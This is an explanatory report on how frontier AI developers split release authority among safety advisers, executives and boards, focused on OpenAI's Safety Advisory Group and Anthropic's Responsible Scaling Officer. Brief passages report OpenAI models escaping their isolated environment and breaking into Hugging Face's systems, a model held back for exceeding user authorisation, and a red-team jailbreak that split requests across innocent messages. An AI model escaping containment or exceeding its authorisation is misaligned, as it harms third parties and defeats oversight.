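# Advisory or binding: how much power AI developers give their internal safety bodies over releases

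## How a release decision is made, and what "advisory" and "binding" mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a new model to the public, its staff test whether the model could help someone do severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into well-guarded computer systems. Someone then has to weigh the results and decide whether to release the model.

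Many developers publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which capabilities they test for, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides on releases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a policy. The power these companies give their safety staff varies a good deal. A safety group may only advise the executives who decide, a named officer may have to agree before the launch, or a board committee may be able to undo the decision afterwards. One company can have several of these arrangements at once.

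From outside it is often hard to tell which arrangement a company has. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The rules for making a go/no-go decision came out fairly well, with ten of the twelve companies scoring 50% or higher. Yet the same researchers found it unclear, at most of the companies, who has the final decision or a veto. A company can write down good criteria for a launch and still leave vague who may insist on them. (The scores also measure only what companies have written, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.)

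### From tests to a decision

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says most of the risk work should happen before the final training run begins, partly because a team that leaves it to the end works under a release deadline. In practice, testing continues through training and up to launch. Automated tests come first, since a company can run them cheaply on every candidate model. If the scores approach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, specialists investigate further and may run laboratory studies or bring in outside experts. They also do red-teaming. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes this as deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. She notes that much of this testing still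 happens inside the companies.

The findings then go into two reports, or two halves of one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, while Anthropic covers both subjects in a single Risk Report. The capabilities half covers what the model can do with few restrictions, so testers try to use a version that almost never refuses. The safeguards half lists the ways the harm could happen, the measure that blocks each one, how well each measure worked in testing, and the known gaps.

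The next step is to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. People usually disagree at this step because almost no company has put a number on how much residual risk is too much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* shows how a company could do so in principle. In its fictional example, if a model scores 60% on a certain hacking benchmark, the company must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in damage under 1%. According to the same paper, though, current methods make such links hard to establish. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and found that the policies rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable". Two careful people can read the same reports and disagree about what is acceptable, so it matters a great deal whose judgment counts.

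A developer can release a model, hold it, or release it on narrower terms, such as access for vetted customers only. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News attributed the choice to the company without naming the person or group that made it, so readers can't tell whether a safety body stopped the launch or executives reached the same view on their own.

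After release, staff watch for misuse and signs that the safeguards are failing, and a board or an outside reviewer may re-examine the decision.

Companies also use new models internally before release, often for months, and outsiders know far less about how they approve that use than about how they approve releases, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A launch decision could not have prevented this because the models were still in testing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in response. By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before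 public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Who assesses, advises, decides and oversees

This process involves four roles. Assessors run the tests and write the reports. Advisers read the reports, look for weaknesses and recommend what to do. A decider makes the release decision. Overseers, who usually sit on the board of directors, check that the decider had good grounds and can sometimes step in.

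Older industries try to keep these jobs apart to limit conflicts of interest. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adopts a model many of them use, in which managers take risks, risk specialists advise and challenge those managers, and internal auditors check both on the board's behalf. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a senior executive who is accountable for the risk process but makes none of the risk decisions, since without such a person short-term pressures like deadlines are likely to prevail.

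AI developers mix the jobs of advising, deciding and overseeing more freely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy and also approves releases, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't work out whether to class that officer as a decider or an adviser. For systems used internally, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that one team assess each new system and a separate board both approve its use and oversee the team. An adviser who must also approve a release gains some power over the outcome, but she shares responsibility for the launch she is supposed to judge.

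### Advice, vetoes and the powers in between

A safety body's judgment is advisory if the decision-maker can go ahead despite it. It is binding if the person who wants the release cannot override it alone. A few distinct powers fall between or outside these two categories.

| Power | What it amounts to | If the body says nothing | Who can override it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory recommendation | A judgment that the decision-maker must or may hear but is free to reject | The launch goes ahead | The decision-maker, alone | Before the decision |
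| Veto | A power to stop a release that the person who wants it cannot override alone | The launch goes ahead | Someone above both sides, often the board | Before the launch |
| Joint sign-off | Two named people must both approve | The launch waits | Someone above both signatories, if the rules allow it | At the decision |
| Power to delay | A power to hold a release for a set time, or until the company meets a condition | The launch goes ahead | Nobody until the time runs out, then the decision-maker | Before the launch |
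| Right of reversal | A higher body's power to undo a decision | The decision stands | Usually nobody inside the company | After the decision |

An override here means a decision to go ahead with a release against a safety body's recommendation or refusal. A body's title is a poor guide to whether its power is advisory or binding, because a "safety board" may only advise and a single officer may be able to stop a launch. Four questions classify these arrangements better than titles do.

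A plain veto and a joint sign-off both let a safety body stop a launch, but they have different effects when the body doesn't respond. If an overworked safety team misses its deadline, a plain veto lets the model ship because nobody objected in time, whereas joint sign-off holds the release until the team approves it. Joint sign-off is safer against neglect, but it also delays harmless launches until someone has time to review them.

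**Who can override it?** A safety body is advisory, however formal its procedures, if the person who most wants the launch can set its view aside without asking anyone. It is also advisory if an executive can bypass it by deciding before its advice arrives or by classing a new model as a minor update that needs no review.

**Who can remove its members?** The table has no column for this because you can't tell the answer from the name of a power. A veto is much weaker if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it at any time than if only the board can.

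A safety body that acts before the release decision only has to keep things as they are, while one that acts afterwards has to learn of the decision, meet, and reverse a process already under way.

Every binding power in the table rests on rules that the company wrote for itself and can rewrite. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For now, a binding power constrains executives mainly because the company has said it does.

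### Independence and accountability

Independence is the ability to reach and state a judgment without fearing or depending on the people it affects. A body may be independent in some ways and not in others. The most obvious factors are who picks its members, how long they serve, and who can remove them. Pay also matters, because a reviewer who owns company shares may lose money by delaying a launch. A safety group also needs its own budget of staff and computing time, or it can only check other people's work.

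Control over information is easy to overlook. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models from within the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it separately. Apollo doesn't take orders from OpenAI's executives, but it depends on them for some of what it can prove in public.

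The last part is the reporting line. Internal auditors in listed companies work for the company but report to the board's audit committee, so that their findings don't go to the managers they examine, who could suppress them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. Preferably, they also don't depend on the company's goodwill for their livelihood. Nobody on a developer's payroll could meet this standard, so an internal safety body can't be independent in the way an outside reviewer can, even if it has a protected term, its own budget or a direct line to the board.

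Accountability is a different property, which exists only where an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A committee that publishes its reasons is open, which has some value, but it isn't accountable if its readers can't impose consequences.

Independence and accountability conflict because they often depend on the same power. If a chief executive can dismiss the safety officer, the officer is answerable for a foolish refusal, but she also has a reason not to refuse. If nobody can dismiss her, she can speak freely, but nobody can hold her to account for blocking good models for bad reasons or approving dangerous ones. Companies can ease the conflict by moving the power to the board, which has less at stake in any single launch. Some conflict remains because the board also has an interest in the company's revenue, and someone has to hold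 the board to account.

### An invented launch, one week out

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model on Friday the 20th. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, and its main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests that look like preparations for an attack. A week before the release, the red team reports that it got past the filter in 9 of 60 attempts by spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages. The company's target was 1 in 60. Engineers say a repair will take three weeks, but a large customer has already scheduled its own product launch around the 20th. The company's safety body reads the report and finds the safeguards inadequate.

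Suppose first that the body is advisory. It recommends a three-week hold or, failing that, a release to vetted customers only. For the launch to stop, the chief executive has to read this and agree with it, and then has to call the customer. The body's tools are the quality of its evidence and the awkwardness of a written warning that the board, a court or a newspaper might one day read. If he looks at the 9 in 60, reckons that rival models leak more, and launches, he has broken no rule. (He holds formal authority, the right to decide. On many other days the body may hold real authority, actual control over the outcome, because he simply follows its advice.)

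Under joint sign-off, the launch needs signatures from both the chief executive and the safety officer, so on paper she can stop it by refusing to sign. In practice, her refusal stops the launch only if several other conditions hold. The red team's report must reach her before the 20th. The rules must cover this launch, so that nobody can avoid them by relabeling the model as an update. The chief executive must not be able to replace her or transfer her signing authority to a deputy by Thursday. She must also hold out for three weeks while everyone in the building knows she hasn't signed. She may well compromise by signing for a release to vetted customers. Her refusal would then have changed the launch without stopping it, which a recommendation could also have done if the chief executive had been willing.

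Where the board can reverse a release decision, the chief executive still decides alone, on Wednesday the 18th, to go ahead. A committee of outside directors can overturn that, but only if someone tells them quickly. Enough of them must then meet by Thursday night, follow a technical dispute about a filter, and vote against him, probably after hearing his account of it first. They are much more likely to succeed if the rules require him to notify them before any launch. The power to impose a fourteen-day delay would also help, but the repair takes twenty-one days, so they would have to act again.

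Suppose nobody tells the committee until Monday the 23rd. It can still order the company to withdraw the model, and the company can switch it off within hours. But customers will have had the model for three days by then, and they will keep any attack methods they got from it. If the company had published the model's weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone run it on their own machines), the committee could still reverse the decision, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

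## Advice to executives who decide: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a panel of the company's senior staff. It reviews the evidence on frontier models and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called the group "cross-functional", meaning that its members come from different parts of the company. The group's rules are in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), mostly in Appendix B.

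### From the test results to the chief executive

OpenAI uses the framework to track three dangerous abilities, which are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

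The SAG starts with the Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", OpenAI's term for the slower specialist testing that can follow the automated tests. The SAG is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so the scores alone don't settle the question.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG turns to the Safeguards Report. Under section 4.2 it considers what the model can do, how someone could turn that into severe harm, and how well each safeguard works. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. It then has three possible findings:

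1. It is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it recommends release.
2. It wants further testing of the safeguards.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and it recommends different release conditions or stronger safeguards.

None of these findings is an outright refusal. Even the third comes with a proposal, and the SAG must try to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. In the invented launch described earlier, it would probably reach the third finding and propose either a three-week delay or a release to vetted customers. The SAG could still recommend safeguards that would take a year to build, which would be much the same as a refusal, but the rules push it to look for a way to ship. The framework also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize". Staff choose a measure and a target for each safeguard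 case by case, and the SAG judges whether the safeguards together are enough.

The recommendation then goes, with reasons, to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release and whether to accept any residual risk, and can therefore agree with the SAG that a serious risk remains and go ahead anyway. In the framework, OpenAI also commits to releasing High models only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, but the same executive makes the final decision within management on whether a model meets that condition. The board can step in, using powers described in a later section.

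Appendix B does not limit whom the chief executive may designate, so he could choose the head of safety or the head of the product awaiting launch.

The clause that reveals most about the SAG's power, at the end of the list of its duties, says that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation. The SAG therefore cannot "filibuster", as US senators do when they talk at length to prevent a vote. This could mean only that the SAG can't stall a launch by withholding its recommendation, or it could mean that the chief executive may approve a launch the SAG has never looked at. The word "filibuster" suggests that OpenAI had the narrower meaning in mind, but the clause as written allows both. The SAG must still review every launch that falls under the framework, but it has no right to make a launch wait for its review.

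Employees can check on their executives to some extent. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who overrides the SAG therefore has to expect that colleagues will find out. Employees may also report violations of the framework, though overriding the SAG isn't one. For a major release, OpenAI commits to publishing its own reasoning but not the SAG's recommendation, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI followed it.

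### What the SAG settles itself

The SAG has the final word on a few matters, all of which come before the release decision. The main one is the threat models, each of which describes how a particular severe harm could come about with a model's help and sets the level of ability at which OpenAI should start to worry. OpenAI's staff write and maintain one for each tracked ability, and the SAG reviews and approves them. This is a real power, because the thresholds determine which launches need a Safeguards Report. The SAG also uses this power early, usually when there is no launch date or waiting customer to add pressure.

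The SAG also decides unclear cases of whether a model falls under the framework. This stops a product team from skipping the review by calling a new model a minor update, but only if somebody questions the label. Versions that OpenAI has compressed or fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have grown a lot. The staff who build such a version are likely to be the first to know whether they have.

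The SAG can also request more evidence by calling for deep dives or asking outside experts for their opinion on the material it is reviewing.

Mistakes at this early stage can do as much damage as a bad release decision. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Better threat models, or an earlier decision to treat the model as dangerous, might have prevented that mistake.

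### The December 2023 version

OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework, labelled "beta", on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The SAG was already advisory. The chief executive or a designated person made the final decision, and the chair had the last word within the SAG. The clause about filibusters has kept nearly the same wording since then, but OpenAI has changed the arrangements around the advice.

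| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG and its chair | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who receives the SAG's cases | Leadership, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership |
| What the board receives | Documents without having to ask, and a monthly report from the Preparedness team | "Visibility into processes", and reports if it requires them |
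| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with some limits |
| What the SAG settles itself | Nothing about models or thresholds; it assesses cases and forwards them | Threat models, and unclear cases of what the framework covers |
| Condition for release | A risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

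Version 2 gave the SAG some say over definitions but no longer had its cases go to the board automatically. Under the 2023 text, the chair sent each case to the chief executive and the directors at the same time, so an executive who rejected the advice knew that the board already had it. In version 2 the directors may ask for the same papers, but nobody has a standing duty to send them. OpenAI may well send them anyway. The 2023 text also described consulting the board on appointments as normal practice for important roles, and OpenAI may have kept that practice even though version 2 doesn't mention it. The board had set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases, so by 2025 a group of directors was responsible for requesting such papers.

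Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a model that scored "high" or "critical" after safeguards could not ship. Executives could get around this only by approving a lower score, which they could do because leadership had the final say on changes to the scorecard. Under version 2, they need to be satisfied that the safeguards are good enough, which is a looser test. OpenAI made the change for a technical reason. It used to measure the remaining risk by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, but it now considers that method flawed and examines each safeguard separately. The new method is probably better science, but it also gives the person who decides more room to disagree with the advisers while staying within the rules.

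OpenAI also dropped the requirement to hold emergency safety drills at least once a year, citing a shift towards continuous red-teaming.

### Which rules are in force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In the new document, the company promises to write down why a model's risks are acceptable, informed by recommendations from the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". It's unclear whether that phrase applies to the SAG or only to the outside experts. The document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for the details of release decisions, so the SAG's power is the same in both.

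OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under the California law, so that is the document whose breach could bring a fine. But it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring the SAG. The company promises a justification informed by recommendations, and an executive can read a recommendation, reject it and still have been informed by it. The SAG also has a smaller role in changing this document than in changing the Preparedness Framework, where it reviews every proposed change and makes a recommendation. Under the newer document, the SAG, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and others may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process.

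OpenAI then announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which, according to Constantin, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In Constantin's account, the most concrete item in the announcement was a monitoring system that checks every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). It should raise an alert within 30 minutes and requires roughly 20% extra computing.

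OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model under the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 version. On 5 November, it gave a second model the same rating under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No replacement appears in the public record up to 18 November 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the best guide to what the SAG can do.

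It fits the situation badly, though. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Version 2 required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in place. OpenAI had slowed work on the model in August, and *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so the company can argue that it specified them, though in a different document. Appendix B did not give the SAG the right to insist on having the new rules first.

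### The case for leaving the decision with an executive

The simplest argument for OpenAI's design is that one person is responsible for the decision. If a release goes wrong, the chief executive can't say a committee approved it, because the committee only advised. The chief executive also controls the budget, and Appendix B makes leadership responsible for funding the framework's implementation, including extra work on safeguards. If the SAG finds that a filter lets harmful content through, the chief executive can assign thirty engineers to fix it, move the launch date, or call the customer who is waiting. A safety group with a veto could only hold the launch until someone else acted.

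A related argument is that specialists should judge how often a filter fails, but whether the remaining risk is worth taking also depends on what the model is good for. A group whose job is to assess severe harm has no particular skill at judging that. For example, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical on 5 November, is built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. An attacker would want the same ability. Somebody has to weigh the repaired browsers against the possible attacks, and consider whether a rival will release something similar next month with weaker protections. On this view, that is a business and political judgment that belongs to the person who runs the company.

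The framework itself doesn't divide the work so cleanly. Section 4.2 requires the SAG to consider the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. So the experts have already considered competition when the executive sees their assessment. They also have to make value judgments, since nobody can say that a risk is "sufficiently" small without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. The argument is still partly right, because an executive does know more than the SAG about benefits and rivals. That is a reason to let her weigh them, but it doesn't show that her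 view should prevail when the experts think the safeguards have failed.

The most interesting argument for keeping the SAG advisory is that advisers who don't make the decision have nothing to defend, so they can simply report what the tests show. If the SAG could block launches, its members would have to defend each delay to angry colleagues, and each approval if something later went wrong. Product teams would bargain with them. A member who had approved a model in March would find it awkward to report in June that its safeguards were poor, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

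### Auditors and data protection officers

Two older professions work on this principle, and both have written it into their rules.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's international standards, has long told auditors who help managers build risk controls not to take over managing the risks themselves. It also presumes that an auditor has lost objectivity if she reviews an operation she was responsible for during the past year. As in the argument about the SAG, the reasoning is that people judge their own decisions kindly. If the head of internal audit believes that managers have accepted a risk the company shouldn't take, she must raise it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve it, with the board, but she isn't responsible for resolving the risk herself.

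The other case is the data protection officer, whom many organisations that handle personal data have had to appoint since 2018 under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The officer advises the organisation and monitors whether it follows the law, but the organisation decides what to do with the data and is liable for it. The organisation must involve the officer properly and in good time in all data protection matters. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can hold other posts in the company, but not ones that create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that such a conflict can arise if the other post involves deciding why and how the company processes personal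 data. EU regulators also recommend that an organisation record its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice.

Both rules support the claim that a company can separate advice from decisions to get better advice. They show what a profession and a legislature believed, but they don't prove that advisers without a veto are franker in practice.

Internal auditors and data protection officers also have safeguards that OpenAI's framework leaves out. An internal auditor who loses an argument with managers has a duty to go to the board. Version 2 gives the SAG no such duty, and it dropped the 2023 rule that directors get a copy of each case. The law gives a data protection officer a right to early involvement, while OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG. The officer is also protected against dismissal for doing her job, but Appendix B gives SAG members no similar protection. Advisers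 in both professions get these guarantees in exchange for giving up the power to decide, but the framework gives SAG members very little in return for giving up the same power.

### Objections from the text, and replies

The chief executive, or his delegate, appoints every member of the SAG, including its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair has the final word when the SAG can't agree. Leadership therefore chooses who settles disagreements over the advice it receives, and members who want another term have some reason to avoid antagonizing leadership.

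One reply is that an executive who packs the panel with agreeable people mostly fools himself, since he carries the risk if they are wrong. Members also need to know the systems well and have colleagues who will tell them things, and the company's leaders are better placed than the board to know who fits. OpenAI says yearly terms bring in fresh views while reappointment preserves experience. Short terms also have the advantage that a member who loses the seat presumably still has a job. These are decent reasons for leadership to propose names, but they don't explain why it should control reappointment alone. The 2023 version at least had leadership consult the board on appointments. A single term of two or three years would preserve experience and remove the incentive to please leadership.

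The SAG's lack of a right to be heard is harder to defend. The chief executive should be able to withdraw a model quickly if it is helping someone attack a power grid, but OpenAI has a separate fast-track rule for emergencies, under which the SAG reviews a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership. The clause that lets leadership act without the SAG also covers ordinary launches. OpenAI could instead let leadership restrict or withdraw a model without the SAG but require it to wait a fixed number of days for the SAG's advice before a release. The SAG would still have no veto and couldn't stall a release indefinitely, but it would have a chance to be heard.

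Critics also complain that the public never learns when leadership has overruled the SAG. The need for frank advice supports OpenAI's position here, because advisers who expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court will write more carefully and probably say less. But OpenAI could, for example, add one line to each release report saying whether leadership followed the SAG's recommendation, which would reveal little about how individual members argued.

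The SAG reviews each proposed change to the Preparedness Framework, and its recommendation then goes through the usual process, which ends with the chief executive. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 would follow the same path if the company kept to its own procedure. Executives could use the rewrite to give the SAG a right to a hearing or to remove it from release decisions. Every internal body works under rules its company can amend, and OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. The SAG's position therefore depends on the directors paying attention to a change in procedure while they have several alarming models to think about.

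### How five other developers divide the work

The SAG is unusual in having a name and published terms. The table compares it with the arrangements in five other policies: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The entries for those five use the 2025 versions, and some details may have changed since, because companies revise these documents often.

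| Developer | Who assesses or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and write a safety case, an argument that its risks are acceptable | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before general release |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed | A leadership team |
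| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | The evaluation team, which reports any crossed threshold to senior leaders, including the chief security officer | Senior leadership |
| xAI | "Risk owners", staff responsible for particular dangers | Not clearly named |

At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as at OpenAI, staff assess and executives decide. Microsoft's policy is the most explicit of the three. Its advisers must argue in their recommendation to the executive officers that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so they do the weighing that OpenAI's defenders would leave to the chief executive. The officers must also check that staff made a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do.

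Google DeepMind comes closest to a binding safety review, because a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds needs the governance body's approval before general release. How binding the review is depends on who sits on that body and who can overrule it, and the policy leaves both largely unspecified. If the members are the executives who want the launch, the arrangement is much like Meta's.

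## Officers who must agree: joint sign-off and the power to refuse

Anthropic is more specific than Google DeepMind about whose approval it requires. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together, so the policy appears to let either of them stop a launch by withholding agreement, which OpenAI's SAG cannot do.

In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to create the post. It also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Both promises lasted through version 2.2. Version 3.0, a full rewrite in February 2026, kept the post but narrowed the promise to pause.

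### What the two of them decide

Under section 3.4 of version 3.0, Anthropic's specialists first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They must then promptly give their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from management.

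The one exception applies when marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose much the same risk. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The exception matters because a company can nearly always find a rival to point to, and in version 3.0 Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Its reason was that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

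Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the argument about competitors played a major role. Section 4 makes the RSO responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the question probably falls to the RSO. An officer who is losing a dispute with the chief executive could bring in the directors and the trustees by ruling that the case depends on what competitors are doing. An officer who wanted the launch could just as easily avoid involving them by ruling that competition was a minor consideration.

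The RSO's other duties in section 4 include approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, and handling reports that someone has broken the rules.

The joint decision in section 3.4 concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of at each launch. Suppose the two officers approve a report in March and a new model is ready in May. If the company determines that the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a discussion of what has changed, but section 3.4 doesn't clearly require a new joint decision. The RSO would have to rely on the duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a term Anthropic doesn't define. Since the RSO also interprets the policy, they could insist that the May launch counts.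 One advantage of the schedule is that each report covers every model then on public release, so the two officers have to review old decisions several times a year.

### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the two approve | A report on one model's capabilities or safeguards | A Risk Report covering many models, and the plans that follow from it |
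| The question | Is the model well below the danger threshold, or are the required safeguards in place? | Is the risk assessment adequate, and do the benefits justify the risks? |
| When the board and the LTBT learn of it | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after the two approve the report |
| When the board and the LTBT must approve | Not required for a release | When marginal risk plays a major role |
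| What the RSO can do alone | Order a full assessment of a model; limit further training of a model just below a threshold; interpret the policy | Interpret the policy; declare a public report significantly redacted, which can trigger outside review |

The change in the question affects the Responsible Scaling Officer most. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict a model unless it could show that the model was far from the threshold or that the safeguards met the required standard. An officer who refused to sign could point to the condition the company had failed to meet. Under version 3.0, the officer has to argue that the risk isn't worth taking, and a chief executive can disagree without being obviously wrong.

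According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic in October 2026 for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The criticism is mostly fair, although the company still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its serious competitors can make such an argument and it hasn't yet matched them. In other cases, whether to delay a release depends on the judgment of the people who sign off on it.

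The old thresholds also required considerable judgment. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy changelog that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but said the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

Under version 2.2, the directors received the decision before the company acted on it, so they had at least a short time to object. They are now told after the two officers have approved a Risk Report, though possibly before some of the releases that rely on it. The RSO also lost the power to order assessments and limit training. That power was part of a testing schedule that Anthropic removed, so the company may not have intended to weaken the post, but the officer now has fewer ways to act before the final decision.

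Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without changing the joint decision or the RSO's duties. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 strengthened the LTBT, which can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the complete report. All staff with regular clearance could previously read it, but Anthropic now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Version 3.4 also calls for "comprehensive internal feedback", where 3.0 called for feedback from "separate internal reviewers". The change is small, but the RSO relies on that feedback to find mistakes in the draft.

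### Whether this is a veto

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read version 3.0 as "establishing veto points with the CSO, CEO, board and LTBT" on big advances in capability. (The CSO is the chief science officer.) The reading is right only if the chief executive can't go ahead when the RSO refuses. Anthropic doesn't cover that case in version 2.2, 3.0 or 3.4. Each version has the two deciding together, with no rule for what happens when they disagree.

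The wording suggests that either officer has a veto. Section 3.4 gives the decision to the chief executive *and* the RSO, whereas Anthropic uses "or" elsewhere in the policy when one person's opinion is enough. For instance, a published report counts as significantly redacted if that is the judgment of "the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT". The natural reading of Section 3.4 is that both officers must make the determination before the launch can go ahead.

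But the RSO is "a designated member of staff", and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long they serve or who may remove them. A chief executive who couldn't overrule an officer might be able to appoint a new one. The policy also includes approving relevant decisions in a list of the officer's tasks, but this doesn't quite establish that a launch without approval is forbidden.

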